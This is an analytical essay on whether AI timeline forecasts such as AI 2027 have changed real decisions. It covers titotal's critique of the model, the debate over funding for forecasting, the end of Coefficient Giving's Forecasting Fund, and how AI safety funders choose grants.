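His most serious complaint was about the accelerating curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the doubling times add up to 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + …, which never exceeds 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2029, however short it was at the start.

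A Reddit user had already shown how strange this curve is by starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. That start is 60 billion times shorter, so reaching the same milestone takes about 36 more doublings. The ten doublings from 15 minutes take about 29 months, and the 36 extra ones add only about 15 months. When the Reddit user ran the full simulation, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

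The AI Futures Project conceded that it had implemented the curve in a "quick-and-dirty way" that doesn't work for arbitrary starting points, but it still thought the acceleration might be real. Lifland mainly argued that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. titotal doubted this for current systems, which learn from examples, because there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

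He also found that the model fitted the past poorly. When he ran its equation for AI-assisted research backwards, progress in 2025 came out 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated the speedup from AI tools at 3–30%. The write-up described a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning engineering tasks, but the code instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen. titotal first called this a falsehood, then apologised when he noticed that a table in the write-up listed the chosen dates. He also found that a graph the team had shared as its prediction didn't come from the model.

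He argued more broadly that the data don't determine a single curve. METR had 11 data points, and the simulation had at least nine adjustable numbers. He fitted two simpler accelerating curves, with three adjustable numbers each, and they matched the data almost equally well. By 2030, one reaches an infinite time horizon and the other reaches a few months.

Lifland replied to titotal the same day. He agreed that the graph was misleading and that one argument for acceleration was wrong, and paid him a $500 bounty. He defended the model as the "least bad" one available and challenged critics to build a better one. He first wrote that the criticisms wouldn't significantly move the team's median, then added a note that they plausibly would.

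How much this dispute about accuracy matters for a decision depends on the probability at which someone would act. Lifland's revised model still gave a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. He estimated that someone who completely rejected the accelerating curve but accepted his other assumptions would still be above 10%. A person who would act on a 5% chance should therefore do the same thing before and after reading the critique. The shape of the curve matters more to a person who needs a 20% chance, because rejecting the accelerating curve might change their decision.

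### Is doing nothing also a bet?

titotal closed with a complaint about how people use the model. What he opposed most was people "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". He advised them to look for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty, and to avoid any action that could blow up in their faces if they turned out to be badly wrong.

In a comment on titotal's post, Ben West asked which less shoddy model he should base his life decisions on. Another commenter answered that a bad model can be worse than none. His examples were Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake America's, and *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that people used to justify austerity in Europe before critics found a spreadsheet error in it. Gregory Lewis suggested using many different models and giving AI 2027 very little weight.

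People who defend acting on AI 2027 reply that inaction is also a bet. Someone who keeps the same job and pension plan is relying on an unstated forecast that little will change for decades. Shah made a similar argument about Open Philanthropy in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He thought a funder should look for actions that don't depend on the timeline, but should use the best information it has when limiting itself to those actions would forgo a lot of value. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks carrying on as before needs no justification, but it doesn't show that betting on early arrival is better.

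The same defenders say that the known choices are sensible hedges because they do little lasting damage if AI arrives late. That is roughly true of saving. Someone who plans to save the same amount every year for 35 years at a 5% real return, but skips the first three, retires with about 17% less. Working and saving for three more years closes the gap. Postponing children is riskier. A three-year delay usually makes little difference at 25, but at 40 it may mean not having children at all. The risk of dropping out of university to work on AI safety is somewhere in between, since most universities let former students reapply.

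People can't tell from the forecast date alone whether to save more or less. Someone who expects AI to make money irrelevant by that date should save less, but someone who expects to lose their job to AI by then should save more.

The defenders argue that robust plans may not exist in AI governance. A newcomer should go into state-level policy now or work with the current administration if powerful AI is a few years away, but should build expertise in industry or a federal agency if it is thirty years away. A compromise may do badly in both cases.

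These two defences don't fit together very well. If a choice is sensible whether AI arrives in five years or in forty, the person making it only needed to believe that powerful AI might come within a lifetime, and AI 2027's simulation added nothing to that. If no plan works well for both short and long timelines, the date matters a great deal, and so do titotal's objections to the model. Newcomers to governance have the most at stake in whether a timeline model is good.

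Lifland basically agreed with titotal's advice about robustness and said that people mostly shouldn't do things that will go badly wrong if timelines are long. But he found the advice hard to follow without at least a vague idea of how likely each future is, and he wanted to know how much probability titotal put on AGI by 2030. titotal had declined to give a forecast because he thought it would be shaky too, so it is unclear whether the two disagree about what people should do. They do if titotal's probability is around 2%, but if it is around 15%, they may disagree only about how to write up a model.

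Another commenter, Anthony DiGiovanni, doubted that anyone this uncertain should settle on a single probability. He would use a range, and would call one option better than another only if it is better at every probability in the range. For the funder from earlier, whose threshold is 46%, a range of 20–60% would make either project permissible, and a model would help only if it narrowed the range enough to exclude 46%. Ryan Greenblatt objected that an honest range would run nearly from 0 to 1, so the rule would hardly ever recommend anything. DiGiovanni, though the most sceptical of precise forecasts in the thread, agreed that inaction gets no special treatment. He replied that his rule doesn't favour it, because doing nothing is one more option to compare with the others.

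A government that escalates a rivalry because of a wrong forecast puts everybody at risk, whereas a reader who saves too little mostly hurts their own retirement. One commenter thought AI 2027 was a reasonable argument against dismissing the early arrival of advanced AI, but a much less defensible reason to redirect a large share of the world's resources. He worried that others would use it to justify harming relations between the US and China.

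### Do choices move when the dates move?

The authors have moved their forecast dates both earlier and later, which makes it possible to test whether people act on the model's output. If they do, their choices should change when the dates do. A revision should make little difference if they are responding to the story or to a general sense of alarm.

Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time of titotal's critique, as Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, pointed out. According to FutureSearch, a group of forecasters who had built their own versions of the models and expected later dates, the AI 2027 forecasters all drifted towards its position during 2025. Then, in early 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland "snapped back". The AI Futures Project published its new model on 31 December 2025, and in April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder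 went from late 2029 to mid-2028. (The milestones aren't identical, but the direction is clear.)

So a student choosing between a doctorate and a job in AI safety in January 2026 should have leaned more towards the doctorate than one choosing in May 2025, and by May 2026 the job should have looked better again. Comparing new choices like these makes more sense than waiting for people to reverse old ones, because someone who has already left university or turned down a job can't easily go back when the median moves by a year.

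The reported choices can't show such a pattern, because nearly all of them date from the spring and early summer of 2025, before most of the changes to the forecast dates. Many readers probably never learned that the dates had changed. Lifland apologised in June 2025 for putting the revised forecast on the website without announcing it. Later revisions appeared on the team's blog, which had 5,000 subscribers at the time of the funding appeal, about one for every 200 people who had visited the scenario.

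The AI 2027 team knew about every revision to its forecast, so its own plans are the closest thing so far to a test of whether the revisions changed decisions. When it asked for money in 2025, the team put a 50–75% chance on making a guide to AGI policy for the US government a priority, and 25–50% on writing new endings to the story, including one with longer timelines. In 2026, after its forecast dates had moved later and then back again, it published *Plan A*, a policy proposal, which is roughly what it had planned before any of the revisions. Kokotajlo did change his advice on one matter, but for reasons that don't depend on whether his median forecast is 2027 or 2029. He now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which would slow China too because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress.

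People whose choices don't change when the forecast does may still be using the model. Like Open Philanthropy's grantmakers, they may be acting on the early scenarios whatever the median is, and the probability of those scenarios may change much less than the median. After the June revision, Lifland still placed 25–40% of the probability before 2028, which would be enough for many people to keep their plans.

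If people changed their plans after AI 2027's forecasts were revised, it would be hard to tell whether the revisions were the cause, since impressive new AI systems influence the forecasters and their readers at the same time. The revisions that followed titotal's critique are more useful evidence. A correction to a curve or a piece of code contains no news about AI, so people who changed their plans in response to it were probably using the model. Career advisers with dated notes from June and July 2025 could check whether anyone did.

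### An experiment on readers

None of these accounts can show what readers would have done without AI 2027, but a randomised experiment could. Researchers would give one group the original story, a second the same story with every date moved eight years later, a third only the simulation's probabilities, and a fourth an unrelated article of the same length. Before reading, immediately afterwards and some months later, they would ask everyone for their probability of powerful AI by 2030 and their views on a pause. They would also offer a choice with real consequences, such as keeping a cash bonus or giving it to an AI safety charity.

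If the first two groups gave away the same amount, the date wouldn't have affected how much they gave. If the first group changed much more than the third, most of the effect would come from the story.

This kind of experiment needs far more people and time to detect career changes than changes in belief. Suppose answers to the probability question typically differ by about 30 percentage points from person to person, and the story moves the average by 10. Researchers would need about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Now suppose 2% of people would move into AI safety within a year anyway, and the story raises this to 3%. For the same chance of detecting that effect, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group and would have to follow them for a year. Across a million readers, the one-point rise would mean 10,000 more people moving into AI safety,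 so an effect too small for a modest experiment to detect could still be the most important one AI 2027 had.

A fifth group could read titotal's critique right after the original story. If its members gave the same probabilities and donated the same amount as people who read only the story, the quality of the simulation would have made no difference to them.

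## Why has so little evidence been published?

Evidence that AI forecasts improve decisions may be scarce because the forecasts don't improve them, because the successful cases are confidential, or because no one with funding has looked for such cases. In 2026, people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as it can, argued about this publicly. The movement's donors had paid for much of the forecasting field, and some people wanted them to stop funding it.

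### Nearly $100 million

Marcus Abramovitch, who wanted to end funding for forecasting, estimated that it had received nearly $100 million. By his account, the Forecasting Research Institute received tens of millions of dollars, and several forecasting platforms, toolmakers and training organisations received millions each. Abramovitch would gain status if everyone thought forecasting was useful. He had been the top-ranked forecaster for about a year on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, and had won a mid-five-figure sum on a real-money market.

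Abramovitch thinks the funders started with a tool and then looked for problems it might solve, as blockchain enthusiasts did. He can point to results from other work that effective altruists fund, such as hens that no longer live in cages, about 200,000 lives saved by one malaria charity, and AI bills that legislatures passed or nearly passed. But he knows of no decision that a forecast has demonstrably improved. He accepts that the early grants were justified because donors who make long-shot bets expect most of them to fail. But he argues that such donors are looking for a very large success, so they have to stop when none appears.

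He was mostly attacking tournaments and prediction markets, where many people each spend a little time on a precisely worded question. He also expects AI 2027's predictions to fail and to embarrass people who work on AI safety. One of the forecasters behind AI 2027 answered that he, too, is less keen on tournaments than on work like AI 2027 and Open Philanthropy's reports. He values that work mainly for new ways of thinking about the problem rather than for specific numbers. If this forecaster is right, looking for decisions that a number changed would miss most of the benefit. But funders would then have little reason to pay for the simulation that produces the numbers.

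### The institute's reply

Josh Rosenberg, chief executive and co-founder of the Forecasting Research Institute, shared many of the concerns. He wrote that forecasting research had fallen far short of what he had long dreamed of. He was also disappointed by typical experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of AI capabilities, which often underestimate progress.

Rosenberg nevertheless thinks the research has already influenced important decisions. The institute has informed AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company needs as its models become more capable. It has also advised senior US national security officials and informed research at US and UK government agencies. He can't publish most of the details. The main case he could discuss openly was the benchmarks call. The tournament may have shaped what the funder asked for, but it probably didn't cause the call.

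One partly public case involves ForecastBench, the institute's test of how well AI systems forecast. Its results suggested that AI could match the best human forecasters within about a year if the trend continued, which interested senior people in US national security. Rosenberg counts this as an example of decision-makers paying attention to forecasts and using them, but he doesn't say what they decided.

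Rosenberg also objects to comparing forecasting with malaria nets. A trial can count deaths with and without nets, whereas a forecast has an effect only by influencing someone's decisions. He would compare his institute with Epoch AI, the statistics site Our World in Data and policy think tanks, whose benefits are spread across many readers and hard to measure. He argues that governments and philanthropists spend many billions of dollars on AI policy, so it is reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on knowing what to expect.

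Abramovitch could be right. If forecasts made $10 billion of spending 1% more useful, they would be worth $100 million, about as much as he says the field has cost. But nobody has measured whether forecasts have this effect, and they would do equal damage if they made the spending 1% less useful.

Rosenberg argues more convincingly that people already choose careers and policies because of dramatic claims about AI, so a decision-maker who ignores careful forecasts may rely on careless ones instead. The comparison is then with a worse forecast rather than no forecast. An evaluator would still have to show that the careful forecast led to a different choice.

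### "Informed" and "improved"

Abramovitch replied that it is hard to convince people of something when their jobs depend on not believing it, and he told Rosenberg to assume that his own view of forecasting is too favorable. Rosenberg's claims could still be true, but outsiders should discount his summary of secret successes because his institute depends on such successes.

Another participant objected that saying forecasts had informed a policy doesn't show whether the policy got better. A third thought the institute might have made things worse. He argued that AI companies' scaling policies are weak or ignored, and that superforecasters who put the risk of human extinction at 1% are bad advisers. Rosenberg answered that the institute's work on these policies has mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. That addresses the point about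 extinction, but agreement between forecasters and specialists wouldn't necessarily lead a company to choose better safeguards.

One person pointed out that anyone who dismisses forecasts for shifting a decision by only 1–2% should be just as sceptical of most research funding. A stricter participant replied that he wanted to count only decisions that forecasts had determined, just as evidence of lead poisoning led governments to ban leaded petrol. The first point is fair, and it is a reason to ask for an estimate of how much each forecast contributed.

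### The end of the Forecasting Fund

*New Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024) announced that Open Philanthropy had made forecasting an official focus area, with two full-time staff. On 25 February 2026, the organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, updated its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting and reasoning tools to announce that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It had planned to award $8–10 million through that call and now expected to fund fewer projects.

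Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund has been inactive since 30 March, but the organisation still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including the one for transformative AI. According to one participant in the debate, the Forecasting Fund granted $15.9 million in 2025, and Abramovitch expected the organisation to keep giving forecasting at least $5 million a year.

Coefficient Giving gave no reason for the closure in either notice. In the organisation's letter of 12 March, Berger discussed staff departures, new funds and plans for growth, but didn't mention the closure. He wrote that nearly every fund had a higher budget in 2026, so a general shortage of money probably doesn't explain it. The organisation may have thought poorly of the results, or it may have wanted AI specialists to judge AI forecasting grants. Outsiders can't tell, so they shouldn't count the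 closure as evidence that forecasting failed. Another funder, EA Funds, lists forecasting among the fields that its new Transformative AI Fund will support.

### Too early to judge

Many of the outcomes that matter lie years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 participants on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Those scores can't show whether the participants' forecasts about 2100 were accurate.

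Because results take time to appear, nobody can show that AI forecasts have improved them. That delay doesn't explain why hardly anybody can show that a forecast changed a plan, since a changed plan can be documented right away. A foundation that moves $5 million between programmes because of a forecast can publish both the original and revised budgets that same year.

Decisions that produce results quickly can help show whether little evidence has been published because too little time has passed. A laboratory that used a 2023 forecast to set its 2025 security budget, for example, already knows what it bought and which attacks the new measures stopped. A researcher could collect the decisions that forecasts are said to have influenced since 2022 and check whether those with results due within two years are better documented than the rest. If they aren't, waiting longer probably won't produce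 more evidence.

### Successes that nobody may describe

Secrecy is a plausible reason. An AI company won't publish its estimate of how much its model helps someone make a biological weapon, and security officials rarely explain what changed their minds. If secrecy explains the lack of published evidence, people who have seen the confidential cases should find them convincing, and open organisations should have published some good cases.

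The second prediction fits the evidence poorly. Coefficient Giving publishes its grants and has fewer secrets to protect than an intelligence agency. Rosenberg says the institute completed commissioned research to inform Coefficient Giving's grantmaking, and the funder could presumably explain how it used at least some of that work. People who changed careers because of a timeline model are also free to say so.

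Outsiders can't test the first prediction yet. The institute has shown its case studies to its funders and asked them to assess the value, but no assessment is public. A reviewer who signed a confidentiality agreement could publish only counts: how many cases the institute submitted, how many had a plan written before the forecast, and in how many the plan changed. These counts would reveal very little about anyone's biosecurity.

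A researcher who works on the Social Science Prediction Platform, where people forecast the results of studies, knew of no randomised trials of forecasting's impact and was working on one. The researcher suggested that people in the field pool their private cases and make rough estimates. The researcher also knew of organisations interested in forecasts that together spend over $100 billion a year, but expected the vast majority to do nothing substantive with the forecasts.

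Abramovitch rightly distrusts any estimate that multiplies a small percentage by a big number. If forecasts reach 1% of that $100 billion, they are worth $10 million a year if they make it 1% more useful, but only $1 million if they make it 0.1% more useful. The researcher answered that an organisation can find the share of spending that forecasts reach by tracking which of its teams use them. It is harder to measure how much the forecasts improve those teams' choices, and pooling private cases would help only if the cases include what each team had planned to do before seeing the forecasts.

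Even a successful audit might provide little evidence about timeline models. One of the institute's panels might help a company choose safeguards better, even if the company gains nothing from a simulation of when AI will automate research.

### Forecasts that changed nothing

A decision-maker can believe a forecast and still have good reason not to change a decision. Open Philanthropy's grantmakers may have had such a reason if the scenarios in which advanced AI arrives early justified the same technical grants whatever the forecast's median date was. There would then be no changed decision to publish, even if the forecast was excellent.

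Leaders can also ignore a forecast that ought to change their plans. The founder of Cultivate Labs, a company that runs internal forecasting for organisations, says his team has worked with more than 150 companies, agencies and think tanks since 2006. He says clients that cancelled did so because too few employees took part or because leaders didn't use the predictions, never because the predictions were too inaccurate. By his account, managers welcomed a forecast that supported their plan and dropped one that would have forced them to admit a mistake or give up some control. He sells forecasting software, so he has a reason to blame the customers, but his account still weakens the case that better accuracy alone would produce better decisions.

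When a plan goes ahead despite a forecast that contradicts it, the decision-maker may have good reasons or may be protecting a reputation. Outsiders would find satisfied readers and an unchanged plan either way. The plan would still look right by the decision-maker's own estimate of the payoffs only if the reasons were good. A researcher with access to one organisation's files could collect every such contradiction over several years, including the ones that nobody acted on, and compare the payoffs.

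This explanation probably accounts for much of why so little has been published about timeline models, because it matches what Open Philanthropy's insiders remember. If so, publishing more about choices the forecasts didn't change would only confirm that the forecasts had no decision value.

### A small circle

The people who make forecasts, pay for them and judge them often know one another. Coefficient Giving funded the Forecasting Research Institute, bought research from it and now receives its private evidence of impact. One participant who criticised part of Rosenberg's defence disclosed that he had an application pending with the institute.

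Two people who have worked in the field have written about its funding. The founder of QURI, which makes software for building probabilistic models, announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that it would stop developing new tools after about seven years. Its funders had included Coefficient Giving and two other grantmakers close to effective altruism, and the founder recalled that two funding programmes interested in such work had "both closed fairly quickly". Sempere (2026), who used to work at QURI, wrote in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* that he felt a bit freer to speak because a grant related to his newsletter would not be renewed. He then discussed the end of the forecasting programme in a section for paying subscribers.

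Remarks like that suggest that grants make people more careful about what they criticise. But friends have good reason to publish their successes, so friendship explains the lack of published failures much better than the lack of published successes. It can explain both only if the friends trust each other enough not to ask for proof. For example, a grantmaker who has known a modeller for ten years may accept a conversation instead of asking for evidence.

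If this explanation is right, reviewers with no grants to lose should judge the same files less favourably than reviewers who have grants at stake. Coefficient Giving could test this at little expense by giving ten finished forecasting projects to one reviewer from each group and comparing their scores.

### An evaluation nobody bought

Proving that a forecast changed a decision takes time, interviews and old drafts, and funders have mostly paid for other work. Coefficient Giving lists four kinds of work for its former fund: forecasting platforms and tools, research on methods, tournaments, and projects that promote forecasting for high-stakes decisions. Three grants in Open Philanthropy's *Mantic AI Forecasting Research* fit that list: $610,000 to improve AI systems' forecasting, $550,000 for software tools and $200,000 for workshops with UK policymakers.

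In its 2026 call, Coefficient Giving asked for forecasts that could guide action. It noted that most people wouldn't know what to do on learning that an election candidate's chance had risen from 45% to 60%. It preferred forecasts of what would happen if a government adopted a particular policy, and was open to funding tests of how relevant AI forecasting tools are. Applicants could also strengthen their case by showing that high-stakes decision-makers wanted the project, though this wasn't required. All of these measures apply before anyone makes a decision, so a tool could do well on them without changing any plans.

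Research on accuracy is easier to fund than research on decisions. A tournament produces scores by a set date, while a study of decisions may yield only a few ambiguous interviews. Cultivate Labs' founder suspects that this is why grantmakers keep funding accuracy and platforms. Rosenberg has been disappointed by most attempts to evaluate think tanks, which suggests that evidence of effects on decisions is often lacking for research meant to influence policy.

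If nobody studied whether these programmes improved decisions, useful programmes should lack published evidence about as often as useless ones. A search of grant databases could show how many awards paid for a study of decisions, and how large they were. Money would not have been much of an obstacle. One per cent of the fund's 2025 grants was about $159,000, which is less than the UK workshops cost and probably enough to pay one researcher to read files for most of a year.

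Abramovitch's point about long-shot bets limits this explanation. Without formal evaluations, people could miss many modest improvements, but they would be unlikely to miss a success large enough to justify all the failures, such as a forecast that led a government to prevent a disaster.

### Questions that officials didn't ask

The director of the Swift Centre, a British organisation that trains people in forecasting, thinks the field has been answering the wrong questions. He was a senior policy adviser at the UK Treasury, where he led the team on the economic and financial response to the war in Ukraine. In his experience, senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, and forecasters then spend weeks wording a question that nobody in the department needs answered. People building AI forecasting tools have told him that their users wanted help finding the right questions more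 than they wanted probabilities.

Even a useful number may not reach the person who decides. An analyst drafts advice for a minister, and senior officials and the minister's private office review it before the minister reads it. According to the director, these reviewers are likely to send back a draft that contains a raw percentage because they find it too technical. He worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly. A model could therefore influence an analyst's advice without appearing in the document that records the decision.

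He has a stake too, since his organisation depends on funders choosing training over platforms, and he admits that he may sound resentful. He says the Bank of England and the team that trains the UK's 50,000 policy officials were once interested in his workshops, but he couldn't get funding to deliver them. Later he worked on a funded study of what stops governments from using forecasts, although he thought he already knew.

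Someone inside a ministry could test his account by taking 50 submissions that used a forecast and comparing the first drafts with the versions the minister saw. If he is right, numbers in the first drafts should be missing from the final versions, and officials who took part in workshops should use forecasting methods more than officials who only received reports. If the numbers are still there and ministers choose the same options anyway, clearance isn't the problem.

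He would count it as a victory if officials reasoned more carefully and exposed hidden risks but gave the minister the same advice. By the definition of decision value, that has no value for the decision at hand, though the habit might improve later ones. His stronger example is of two officials who discover that their probabilities are 40 percentage points apart, because discussing the gap could change the advice.

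Foundations have a similar problem. In 2025, Coefficient Giving closed a separate team that compared priorities within global catastrophic risks. The team's last leader said it had never really found demand for its work. Grantmakers knew their own fields better, and the leadership thought the team was not on track to answer the most important strategic questions. The team did much more than build models, so its closure is only a loose parallel, but it suggests that even a quantitatively minded funder can find general analysis hard to use.

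### Models that don't help

The simplest explanation is that the models don't improve decisions, so there is nothing to publish. According to the Swift Centre's director, the UK government closed an internal forecasting market and US intelligence agencies ended theirs. These closures are evidence about official demand for forecasts, but they provide little evidence about AI timeline models, which few officials have used.

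If the models don't help, careful searches should keep finding no evidence that they do, even with access to confidential files. Funders who receive a model should choose no better than similar funders who don't. Cases where someone followed a model and did worse should be about as common, and the differences about as large, as cases where someone did better. So far, outsiders have found few cases of either kind.

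There are almost no documented cases of AI forecasting models changing decisions. This is better explained by people not acting on the models, or not recording it when they do, than by the models being persuasive but useless. A persuasive model would still change budgets and earn readers' gratitude, even if it didn't inform them. In 2024, one commentator claimed that AI timeline forecasts had probably shifted more altruistic money in recent years than any other kind of research. If so, records of those shifts should be easy to find, but he didn't produce any.

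### How far should silence count?

Silence is evidence against the models only to the extent that it is more likely if they don't help. Suppose an outsider starts at 50%, and takes silence to mean that nobody has published a convincing case of a forecast that changed a choice for the better. The outsider thinks silence is 60% likely if the models help, because of secrecy and missing evaluations. If the models don't help, silence is 95% likely, which leaves 5% for a published case that looks convincing and is mistaken. Then:

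probability that the models help = (0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 39%

The drop from 50% to 39% is modest. A starting estimate of 80% would fall to 72%, and one of 20% would fall to 14%. These numbers are illustrative and depend mostly on the 60% figure.

One way to arrive at 60% is to imagine that useful models would have produced ten real improvements, each with a 5% chance of becoming a convincing public case. The chance that all ten stay unpublished is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Three improvements would probably all stay hidden, but 50 probably would not:

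| Improvements, if the models help | Chance that none becomes public | Probability that the models help, given silence | The same, with an even chance that one cause hides every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 47% | 49% |
| 10 | 60% | 39% | 46% |
| 50 | 8% | 7% | 36% |

The third column assumes that each case becomes public or stays hidden independently of the others. That assumption is too strict if nobody has looked for any of them, because all the cases then stay hidden for the same reason. The last column allows for this.

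Abramovitch's argument is therefore stronger against forecasting in general than against AI timeline models. Forecasting has received nearly $100 million from effective altruists and has had customers in well over a hundred organisations, so if it often improved decisions, somebody should have documented a good case by now. AI timeline models have had far fewer users. Even if they worked, they might have improved only three decisions, so the lack of published cases is very weak evidence that they don't work.

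A proper search would provide much stronger evidence. Suppose a reviewer with access to confidential files would find a convincing case 80% of the time if the models help, and would mistakenly find one 10% of the time if they don't. If the probability that the models help starts at 39%, finding a convincing case would raise it to 83%, and finding none would lower it to 12%.

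## How could funders that use the models be compared with funders that do not?

Comparing how well grants turn out for funders that use timeline models and funders that don't wouldn't show much today. Only a few organisations give large sums to AI safety, they share money, advisers and grantees, and it is hard to tell which of them use a model at all. One funder could learn more by giving a model's output to randomly chosen reviewers, much as economists gave a monsoon forecast to farmers in a random selection of Indian villages.

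### How the main funders choose grants

Coefficient Giving is the largest of these funders. Its staff expected to give about $1 billion for AI work in 2026 from Good Ventures, its main donor, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Its technical safety team writes up possible areas by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and interviews outside experts. It also pitches neglected work to potential grantees and processes incoming proposals, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for trainees on the team. For AI governance, Coefficient Giving invites expressions of interest in listed subject areas and evaluates them as they arrive. Neither process requires a timeline model, though a grantmaker's own timeline will affect which projects look important.

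The staff also report that "as our AI timelines shorten" they have moved effort towards gaps for which they had received no good applications. Filling those gaps takes strategy work and headhunting, so they closed a request for proposals to free up time. Unlike Berger's explanation of the 2025 increase, this account links a change in grantmaking to timelines. But the staff do not name a model there, and their timelines may have shortened because they watched AI systems improve.

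The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses the most numerical method. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve recommenders each wrote a marginal utility function for every application, showing how much good each additional amount of money would do. They adjusted these functions as they talked to each other. Tallinn wrote similar functions for how much he wanted to defer to each recommender, and could adjust the final amounts. The algorithm, as the fund described it for an earlier round (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023), takes the recommenders in turn and allocates money according to each one's function.

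Suppose a recommender values successive slices of $100,000 at 10, 6 and 3 for a short training course, and at 8, 7 and 5 for a new academic field. With $300,000 to allocate, the course gets one slice and the field gets two. The recommender then sees a timeline model, decides that early arrival is likelier, and raises the course's values by half, to 15, 9 and 4.5. Now the course gets two slices and the field gets one. The model has changed where $100,000 goes, but only through the values the recommender entered, because the process has no separate input for an arrival date.

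The fund recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025. The largest on its list, $2.035 million, went to the AI Futures Project, and Metaculus, a forecasting site, got $750,000. But a fund could pay for forecasts without using them to choose grants.

The Long-Term Future Fund makes much smaller grants. One manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved a grant if the average passed a threshold, most recently 2.9. In *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a member of the fund guessed that managers made explicit back-of-the-envelope calculations for 5–20% of grants. A timeline forecast could easily decide a grant without appearing in any calculation. For example, if three managers average 2.7 and one raises their score by a point after reading a forecast, the average becomes 3.03 and the grant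 is approved.

Governments fund this research too. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with partners including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, and invited proposals on a list of research problems. A forecast could affect which problems such a list includes, since some would take a decade to solve.

### Three users against three non-users

The comparison requires sorting these funders into users and non-users. Open Philanthropy's staff built the best-known early models, but insiders mostly remember planning for the early arrival of advanced AI whatever the median forecast was. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process has no step that uses a model, but one of its 2025 recommenders was Zvi Mowshowitz, who analyses new timeline forecasts on his blog. These funders are probably all users if the term covers any funder where somebody reads the forecasts,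 but there may be no users if it covers only funders that feed a model's probabilities into a formula for choosing grants.

Suppose researchers define what counts as using the models, find three users and three non-users, and rank all six by how well their grants turned out. If the models made no difference, the users would still take the top three places 1 time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three funders out of six. That result would just reach the usual standard for statistical significance, and only if the researchers had decided beforehand to look for a benefit and not for harm. If the weakest user ranked just below the strongest non-user, the chance of a result at least that favourable to the users would be 1 in 10. With four funders on each side, the chance of the users taking all the top places would fall to 1 in 70, but eight comparable funders would be hard to find.

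Even if funders divided perfectly into those that use the models and those that do not, differences in their results could have other explanations. The funders differ greatly in size. From March 2022 to March 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million, or about $35,000 each, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants in 2025 averaged somewhat under $800,000. A large funder can recruit a founder and build an organisation around them, which a small one can't. Funders' rules also differ. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can't recommend money for an independent researcher without a charity to host the grant, and it warns applicants that its recommenders change every round and may have different opinions.

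The effect of using a model is harder to separate from a funder's existing beliefs than from its size. A funder that already expects AI to arrive soon is more likely to commission a timeline model and to pay for urgent work. If AI does arrive soon, that funder's grants will look wise even if nobody there used the model.

The funders also influence each other. The Long-Term Future Fund reported in *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues) that it had received $675,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, about two-thirds of what it granted in that round. Leaders across the field also hold similar views. In a February 2026 survey of 59 of them, the median respondent saw an even chance of AGI by 2033. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Shah wrote that admirers of Open Philanthropy and admirers of Yudkowsky both tend to underestimate how much they defer.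 A funder that doesn't use the models may therefore have picked up a model's date from others, which would make the models look less useful than they are.

Shared grantees also make the difference between funders look smaller. Coefficient Giving funds the training scheme MATS, for instance, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $289,000 for it in 2025. Suppose a funder that uses the models and one that does not each make 100 grants, of which 40 go to the same projects and succeed 35% of the time. On the other 60, the user succeeds 40% of the time and the non-user 30%. The overall rates are then 38% and 32%, so a ten-point difference on the separate grants shrinks to six points overall. Researchers could drop the shared grants, but the remaining grants are the ones that most reflect the funders' differences in size, rules and taste.

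### What would count as a good result?

Comparing the funders also requires measuring how well their grants turned out. This is hard in AI safety, where funders mostly want to make a catastrophe less likely, because researchers can't observe whether a grant prevented one. If all of a funder's grants together cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, a researcher would need about 13,500 worlds with the grants and 13,500 without to detect the difference reliably.

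Results are easier to count in health and farm animal welfare than in AI safety. When Coefficient Giving listed its biggest successes for its change of name in 2025, it reported more than 100,000 lives saved by health grants and better lives for more than three billion farm animals. For AI safety, it cited "field-defining work" by people it had supported. Even a fair list of successes chosen afterwards gives no success rate, because it leaves out the failures.

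Evaluators therefore use substitutes such as jobs, papers and later funding. One of the better figures is that at least 80% of MATS alumni work in the field. But MATS admits only 4–7% of applicants, and many of those admitted might have entered the field anyway. If half of the alumni would have, MATS accounts for only 30 of the 80 percentage points. A job at an AI company also counts the same whether the person makes its systems safer or only easier to sell.

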